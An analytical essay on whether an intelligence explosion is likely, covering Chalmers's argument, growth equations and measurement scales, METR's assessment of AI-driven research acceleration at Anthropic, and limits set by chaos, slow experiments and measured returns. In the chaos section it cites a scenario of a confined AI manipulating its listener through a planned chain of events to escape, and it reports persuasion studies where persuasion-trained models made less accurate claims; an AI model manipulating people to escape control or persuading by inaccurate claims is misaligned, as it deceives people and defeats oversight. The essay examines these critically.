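Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on.

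For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually copy, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that engineers will probably build AI by a method they can improve, just as they can improve nearly every program. The third premise rests on Good's argument. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount δ (delta). If each machine can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough of these steps add up to AI++.

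The first two premises require only a ranking of minds. The third also requires distances between them, and ranking a mouse below Einstein doesn't establish how far below it is. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He replies that only measures that fit our intuitions matter. But intuition gives little help with distances. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than they are, but few could say whether that gap was wider than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

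Chalmers calls his most important assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose it fails, and a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they add up to only about 21%.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. This avoids the objection to the linear model of intelligence, because programming ability could explode even if intelligence is made up of many abilities. The problem of scale remains, because the formal version compares ratios of the self-amplifying ability in different systems, and nobody has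 a natural unit of programming ability either.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since his argument may largely depend on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers, so it would produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but nobody expects a teaching explosion, probably because a better teacher can't train pupils to be better teachers without limit. An argument of this form therefore can't establish an explosion without evidence about how much each improvement contributes to the next.

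### The growth equation and the choice of scale

A simple model of such a loop makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dI/dt = I^r

I is intelligence on some scale, t is time, and r sets the strength of the feedback. The results below assume that I starts at 1.

| r | Solution | I at t = 0.5 | I at t = 0.9 | I at t = 0.99 | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
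| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | The same as the last |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | Half as long as the last |

Growth is quadratic when r is 0.5 and exponential when r is 1. For any r above 1, I becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1), which is t = 1 when r is 2 and t = 10 when r is 1.1.

No real quantity becomes infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Sandberg notes that the population stopped following such curves around 1970, but he doesn't think an infinity makes a growth model useless. Physicists take the infinities in Newton's theory of gravity to mark the theory's limits. Similarly, an infinity in a growth model suggests that something the model leaves out will come to control growth before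 the date when the model reaches infinity.

The larger difficulty concerns the scale. Suppose one team of researchers measures machines by I, and a second team measures the same machines by the logarithm of I. When r is 1, the first team sees exponential growth and the second sees a straight line, because ln(e^t) = t. The logarithm doesn't remove the infinity when r is 2. But a third team could use the scale 1 − 1/I, and then

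1 − 1/I = 1 − (1 − t) = t,

which is a straight line from 0 to 1. The machine that the first team would call infinitely intelligent gets a score of 1 from the third.

All three teams rank the machines in the same order and agree about what each can do, and they disagree only about whether there has been an explosion. At least one proposed measure of intelligence does have a ceiling. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can't exceed the score of their ideal agent, AIXI, so intelligence could never grow without limit on that scale, however fast machines improved. The term "intelligence explosion" therefore means little until someone chooses a scale.

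The date when a machine first reaches a milestone doesn't depend on the scale. If a machine first does a month of a researcher's work one year and a decade of it the next, all three teams will record the same two dates. A claim about an explosion is definite if it is about the time between milestones named in advance, or about a quantity that already has units.

### Explosions in things that have units

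An explosion can be defined by the growth of several quantities other than intelligence, such as economic output, which economists measure in money. Sandberg reports that Hanson modelled the history of the world economy as three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. By this measure the industrial revolution was an explosion, since growth became about 144 times as fast, although output remained finite.

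AI researchers have their own measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the tasks a model can do by how long they take a person. Software efficiency is the reciprocal of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so halving the computing power needed doubles the efficiency. Yudkowsky later treated the explosion similarly, as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", the use of mental ability to produce more of it.

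*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes explosions by what has to improve. The first needs only better software, the second also needs better chip designs, and the third needs more chip factories as well. These feedback loops run at different speeds, because a developer can train a new model much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory. The first type could therefore fail to occur while the second or third occurred more slowly.

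Two other Forethought papers from 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and one by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimate whether software alone would be enough. They use a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. (This r isn't the exponent in the growth equation.) Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner only if it needs less than twice as much new research as the last.

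| Returns parameter | Research needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | Twice as much | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 11% less |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 39% less |

Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would soon become very slow at the low end of that range and explode at the high end. The range is so wide partly because the estimates come from a few records of how fast algorithms improved while people did the research. Researchers' computing power also grew over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their ideas.

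The two authors also expect returns to fall as software approaches its limits. Their model gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities may be badly wrong, but the event they refer to is well defined.

### Chip makers, harder ideas and slow experiments

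Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, objected in 2014 that companies are already self-improving superintelligences. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and huge numbers of its own processors to design better processors, yet this has produced decades of steady exponential growth and no sudden takeoff. Naam also argued that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to build as a mind of intelligence 1. This argument has the same flaw as many arguments for an intelligence explosion, because "intelligence 2" has no meaning until someone defines the scale.

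The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case for scepticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an explosion would require extraordinary and long-lasting growth, and gives several reasons not to expect it. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. One slow stage can hold up a whole process. Energy and materials run short. Abilities also tend to grow more slowly than the resources behind them. For example, a chess program needs many times more computing power for each equal gain in rating.

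The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the chip industry. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping up the pace of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This seems to confirm both Naam and Thorstad, but it also suggests a reply to them. Over that period the number of researchers doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 20 times, which puts the returns parameter at roughly five, far above the threshold of one.

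Better chips didn't set off an explosion at Intel, because they didn't increase the number of engineers, which depended on universities and payrolls. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of designers, progress would have accelerated until factories, money or physics limited it. So harder-to-find ideas would prevent an explosion only if the difficulty of finding them grew faster than the supply of researchers. It is uncertain whether this is happening in AI. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that an explosion is therefore less likely.

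In the same summary, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the other side, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI went from useless to superb within a few years, because both reward great persistence in collecting easy results. The comparison is reasonable for research that a computer can check quickly, but weaker where testing an idea means training a large model for weeks.

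Slow experiments may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion in software. Suppose 80% of a project's time goes to thinking and programming, and the other 20% to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part a hundred times as fast and doesn't affect the second, the project takes 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208 of the original time, which makes it about 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and programming took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast. The time spent waiting could shrink too, because better researchers may need fewer experiments and more efficient software makes each experiment faster. But a model that counts only the number of AI researchers leaves this limit out.

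### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's safety policy contains one of the few official tests that bear on an explosion. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In May, METR (2026) criticised an early attempt to assess automated research, a February risk report, for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In August, Anthropic again reported that its models had not reached the threshold, and it let METR check.

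METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3.

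The report rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of research doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast. That is slightly less than a doubling, but the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the difference.

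Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

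Staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered casually and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

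On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. Anthropic said it had based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", so that statement is partly a forecast.

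How much progress appears to speed up also depends on the scale. Suppose a company's models gain 20 points on the index in two years and another 20 in the year after that. On the index, the pace has doubled. By a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, every five points roughly double the length of task a model can do, so 20 points make it 16 times as long. If the models could do one-hour tasks at the start, they could do 16-hour tasks after two years and 256-hour tasks after three. Measured in hours, the pace rose from 7.5 a year to 240 a year, a 32-fold increase.

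A better question is how long Anthropic would have taken, without any help from AI, to get from its best model of October 2025 to its best model of October 2026. That time can be compared with the year it actually took, and because both cover the same progress, the comparison doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. METR tried to answer a similar question with its 80% figure, but nobody can check the answer directly by rerunning the year without Claude.

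METR admits that it could have overstated the acceleration in two other ways. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that earlier progress may have been greater than the data show. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

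### Naam's reading of the laboratories' data

Two months before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to one more, each improvement would currently lead to an average of 0.1 to 0.2 more. A hundred improvements would then lead to between 11 and 25 others before the process died out.

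Naam distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes researchers more productive to a runaway loop with accelerating returns. He thinks the first two types already exist. He expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but doubts it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He recommends Tom Cunningham's guide to the many other meanings of "self-improvement".

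Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. They reached 80% reliability on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach it on tasks of about four hours. Anthropic's data showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none entirely by itself. Naam says the comparison with benchmarks is loose because the tasks are different, but the records are still good evidence that AI was not yet doing AI research without people. METR's interviews support this, since staff said that AI mostly assists people.

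Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, according to Noahpinion. That now looks wrong, but it was defensible on the public evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and Naam didn't have their scores. But faster progress doesn't refute his main claim, because feedback can speed up research and still be too weak to sustain itself.

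### What would count as an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress would keep rising, because each generation of AI would speed up work on the next by more than the generation before it did. Doubling the pace once is not in itself an explosion, because exponential progress that becomes twice as fast is still exponential, with a shorter doubling time.

The published estimates for Anthropic don't establish this. Mowshowitz reports figures of at least 1.5 in September, then about 1.7, then 1.9. These are successive estimates of the speed-up since the older period, not measurements of the pace at three different dates. The first was only a lower bound, and the last rose because METR added newer models. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is also small compared with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

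A convincing test would track the computing power needed to reach a given score on a fixed set of tasks, while AI did all the research and the laboratory kept its stock of chips constant. If software efficiency doubled in six months, then in four, then in less than three, a software explosion would be under way. Foom would also require one laboratory's lead over the others to grow quickly, and METR studied only one laboratory.

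If the doublings instead took six months, then eight, then eleven, software alone would not be producing an explosion. The loops that include chip design and factories could still produce a slower one. A laboratory that kept adding chips would learn much less from either result, because the added chips might have caused the change.

Nobody can run this test yet, because people still make the most important contributions to new models. Until AI can replace them, slow progress is only weak evidence against Chalmers's argument, because its last step begins with a machine that designs better than any person. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future".

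Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Chalmers would call these motivational defeaters, the kind he thought most likely to prevent an explosion. If developers slow down by choice, the absence of an explosion will not show that one was impossible. To make the prediction refutable, a forecaster therefore has to specify the measure, the resources and a date, and say in advance which delays would not count against it.

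## How much more intelligence can achieve

Pinker charges that people treat intelligence as an elixir, by which he partly means they assume that adding more of it will keep solving problems. If the returns fall off quickly instead, a machine could exceed Einstein by as much as Einstein exceeded the average person and still change rather little.

Some people write about AI as if its returns had no limit. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain of writers who treat AGI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace.

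The political writer Richard Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that the main mistake of people who fear AI is to assume that intelligence has no serious diminishing returns. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), he considers how the United States might bring democracy to China. He thinks someone with an IQ of 120 would probably have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He thinks the same is true of predicting the world's GDP in 2250.

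These are guesses. The first problem is hard because it depends on what more than a billion other people and their government want, and the second because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. How much extra intelligence can achieve depends on what is limiting progress.

### Searching for an answer

Pinker told Aaronson that making a scientist a thousand times faster would do little for science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory consists of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n theories to try. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a computer a thousand times faster can search theories with only about ten more choices in the same time. A computer that tried a billion theories a second would need about 40 trillion years to try every theory with 100 choices. One a thousand times faster would need 40 billion years, about three times the age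 of the universe.

Scientists use clues to narrow their search rather than trying every possibility. Imagine a box with 100 switches and one lamp, which lights only when every switch is in the right position. You would have to try one combination after another. If each switch had its own lamp, 100 flicks would be enough. Many real problems are more like the second box, and part of intelligence is noticing the clues they offer. Pinker makes a similar point when he says that progress depends on the quality of the search. His argument concerns the limits of speed and leaves open what a better mind could do. As Aaronson replied, the simulated Einstein would already have the original's talent for finding short cuts.

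In 2018 DeepMind reported a 1,000-game chess match between its program AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, and Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its better judgement about which moves to consider outweighed Stockfish's thousandfold advantage in speed. Pinker was therefore right about speed, but the match also shows that a machine can acquire the quality he said was needed.

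Nobody knows how long a good mind can keep finding short cuts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on Aaronson's blog, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, and said the result would be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis doubts that speed has much to do with Einstein's kind of genius, and thinks a faster Einstein might have finished his great work within a week and then added little. New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) compares ideas to diamonds, which are rare and lie in irregular clusters. On this view, a faster Einstein would have explored the same "intellectual desert" as the real one, only more thoroughly.

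Aaronson admits that this is possible but calls it a radical position rather than a sensible default. Einstein's later career offers the position some support. He spent about thirty years trying to unify gravity with electromagnetism and failed. But for much of that time physicists knew little about the two nuclear forces, so he also lacked facts that faster thinking would not have supplied.

### Predicting what happens next

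In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to show that there is a low limit on how well any intelligence can do some tasks. They imagine a machine with as much thinking power as the laws of physics allow. It could do no better than a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is too easy, and it would also have little advantage over people at some tasks that are too hard.

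Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by a gap L of 5 cm. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The rebound doubles the difference in angle, and the actual path then drifts away from the expected one until the ball reaches the next disc. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least

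2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5.

An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or about 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disc or miss it. Nobody could start with a much smaller error either, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

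Better instruments help only a little. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about four bounces, because 5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125. In a system whose error doubles every hour, the same improvement adds about ten hours. Heninger and Johnson give weather as a real example, writing that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

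This rules out one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a version in which a confined AI makes a remark that causes its listener to speak to the next person in a slightly different tone. This sets off a chain of events, all planned by the AI, that no human could have followed. If conversation is even mildly chaotic, no amount of intelligence could plan such a chain.

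Even if a superintelligence couldn't predict a game of pinball, it might still play well. Heninger concedes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and steer it away from the discs, towards areas where its path is predictable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that this concession defeats the argument, because a player's score depends on control. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic too, yet engineers can hold it in place with fast, fairly simple machinery that corrects each disturbance before it grows. The commenter adds that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another. A government that can't predict hurricanes can still reduce the damage they do by ending subsidies for houses on the beach.

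Controlling a chaotic system requires staying in contact with it, because the system soon stops behaving as intended once the controller loses contact. A reader makes this point in the discussion of *The Power of Intelligence*, a copy of Heninger and Johnson's post on another site. Chaos therefore severely limits a machine that acts once and waits for the result. It would be much less of an obstacle to a machine with sensors, motors and permission to keep making adjustments.

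Heninger and Johnson also suggest that a brain may amplify disturbances the size of an atom, which could make it extremely hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. If so, a simulation could not reproduce exactly what Einstein would have said on a particular day. But a bad night's sleep would also have changed what Einstein said, without making him a different person. Aaronson's example needs only a simulation that behaves as Einstein might have done.

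Aaronson also argues that a brain limited by the birth canal and a tight supply of energy is unlikely to be the best that physics allows. But every task has a limit on how well it can be done. In Go, that limit turned out to be far above the best human players, while in twelve-bounce pinball it is hardly above them. So even if he is right that much better minds are possible, they would hardly improve on us at some tasks.

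### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's other objection to the fast Einstein was that accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would still take as long as they take. The previous section applied this point to AI research, and a formula gives the general case. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for the world, and thinking becomes s times as fast, then the whole project becomes

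1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. The table takes s to be 1,000.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project | Limit if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 5.0 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |

When waiting takes 20% of the time, thinking a thousand times faster makes the work only about five times faster. But the formula assumes that a better researcher would run the same experiments as before, which is unlikely. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples, exactly one of which is infected, and an accurate test takes a week. Someone who tests the samples one at a time may need 19 years. A cleverer researcher can find the infected sample in a week by testing ten pools at once. She gives each sample a different number, written as ten binary digits. She mixes a drop of every sample whose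 first digit is 1 into the first pool, a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on. The test results then give the infected sample's number, with a 1 for each positive pool and a 0 for each negative one.

The researcher has cut 19 years of testing to a week without making the test any faster. She can't get the answer any sooner, however clever she is, because the test takes a week. Intelligence can reduce the number of times a researcher has to wait, and sometimes let her do all the waiting at once, but each wait has a minimum length.

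Historically, researchers often seem to have had the facts they needed long before they made a discovery. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, argues that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which he dates to 1862. Einstein published in 1905, so a better mind might have discovered it 43 years earlier. This overstates the case a little, because later experiments gave physicists more reason to look for such a theory, but most of the delay still seems to have been due to a lack of insight.

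Yudkowsky made the boldest claim of this sort in *That Alien Message* (2008), where he wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame. He did not say that it would prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. It would have no reason to, because the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion near the earth's surface, or less than a nanometre over a one-metre fall. A superintelligence might invent both theories by reasoning alone, but it would need a telescope or a very accurate clock to choose between them.

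### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to transform the world but rejects the elixir view. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, the marginal returns to pilots are low, meaning that hiring more won't help much. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. This means finding out how much being cleverer would help with a particular task, how soon, and which other things would be in short supply. He lists five things that might be in short supply.

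| Limiting factor | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
| Data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict three bodies orbiting one another very far ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
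| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation takes some energy |

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that a superior intelligence would solve every problem within days, to which he answers that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The other is that more intelligence would add very little, because data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress. He finds this just as implausible and points out that obstacles can shrink, though physical laws would remain. For example, an AI might design a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

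He thinks powerful AI could make biology's major discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for others. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing. He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries: the same few people make them repeatedly, the projects are often cheap, and many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier.

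His main example is weaker than it looks. He says that scientists had known about CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. They had seen the odd repeating sequences in the 1980s, but only in 2007 did experiments show that these help bacteria fight viruses. Successful biologists may also make repeated discoveries partly because success brings them money and good students. The estimate raises a practical problem as well. A million artificial biologists could work on many projects at once, but each project would need benches, machines and mice, and there might be too few of these.

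Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complains that Amodei imagines top human experts running faster, and gives no reason why AI should stop at that level. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly but thinks the other factors will eventually limit what the extra intelligence achieves. His forecast may get its first test soon, since he expected the "country of geniuses" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

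Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes larger claims. He suggests that a superintelligence might be as much smarter than us as we are than a beetle or a worm. But he also writes that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might just be a bundle of programs for passing intelligence tests. That is very close to Pinker's remark about the 1970s. Bostrom also expects a very fast mind to prefer working with digital objects, because the physical world would seem so slow to it. Pinker's criticism applies more to Andreessen's alchemy than to Bostrom, and it hardly applies to Amodei.

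### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that these debates confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change its surroundings. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, but they lacked the knowledge, tools and institutions that let us alter the climate and fly to the moon. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

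*Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* similarly distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence", an individual's mental abilities and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in the second sense, whereas IQ tests and benchmarks measure it in the first. Someone who confuses the two might conclude that a machine with twice the test score can achieve twice as much.

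The weaker player in a game of Go can start with extra stones on the board. A commenter on Heninger's pinball article points out that with enough of them, an average player would beat even an infinitely intelligent opponent who found the best move every time. Another commenter replies that people are giving AI as many stones as they can, in the form of money, computers and access to the internet. Both are right, because success depends on resources as well as intelligence, and an AI's owners can supply those resources.

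Narayanan and Kapoor also expect power to arrive slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and institutions change their habits to use them. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to lag decades behind the first.

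Driving is a good example. In 2022 Pinker said he would once have expected AI to overtake human drivers years earlier, but that it still seemed years or decades away. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes were already nearly as safe as human drivers, and that regulation and public fear would delay driverless cars even after they became safer than human drivers. By 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drove nearly all the country's cars.

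The argument from delay is strongest for activities that need a licence, a factory or a fleet. It is much weaker where a program can act through a computer alone, because the same chain of causes may be very short.

### Returns that researchers have measured

Mathematics has few of the obstacles on Amodei's list. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to divide, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People had to translate the problems first, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini worked from the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. OpenAI's proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, if it is correct,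 would extend that progress from competitions to research. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so these results also suggest that machines are getting better at finding proofs without trying every possibility.

Persuasion looks like a harder case, because it depends on what other people are willing to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Three studies led by Kobi Hackenburg bear on this prediction. The first, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), had 24 language models write messages on ten American political issues and measured how much the messages changed the opinions of nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

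The second, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested conversations instead of single messages, with about 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model increased the shift in people's opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Much of the effect came from including more factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

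*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A model can therefore be much more persuasive than the best people even if making it larger adds little. Without this finding, the earlier results could easily have suggested that persuasion has a low ceiling and that people are already near it. The finding counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though not decisively. Donating costs money, but many donors want to do it, and persuading them is easier than persuading people to do something they will regret.

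Language models' scores on written tests have been a poor guide to how much they help in the laboratory. On a test of practical problems in virology, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genes. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

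Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. More people managed to grow cells, including 68.8% of the group with language models and 55.3% of the group without, though chance could explain the gap. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more, but good advice only partly solves problems such as a novice's shaky hands or a contaminated dish.

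Forecasting lies somewhere in between. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, from 2023, 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The best model's gap with superforecasters had shrunk from 0.050 to 0.020 in about two years of development.

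Catching up with the best people is a different matter from leaving them far behind. Suppose an event really does have a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A weaker forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. Perfect skill would improve that score by only 0.01, because the rest comes from the event's own uncertainty. Some uncertainty is only ignorance, though. A person calling a coin toss has to guess, but someone with a fast enough camera might be able to predict how the coin will land. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' remaining error a better mind or better measurements could remove.

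## Whether the existential threat depends on one all-powerful system

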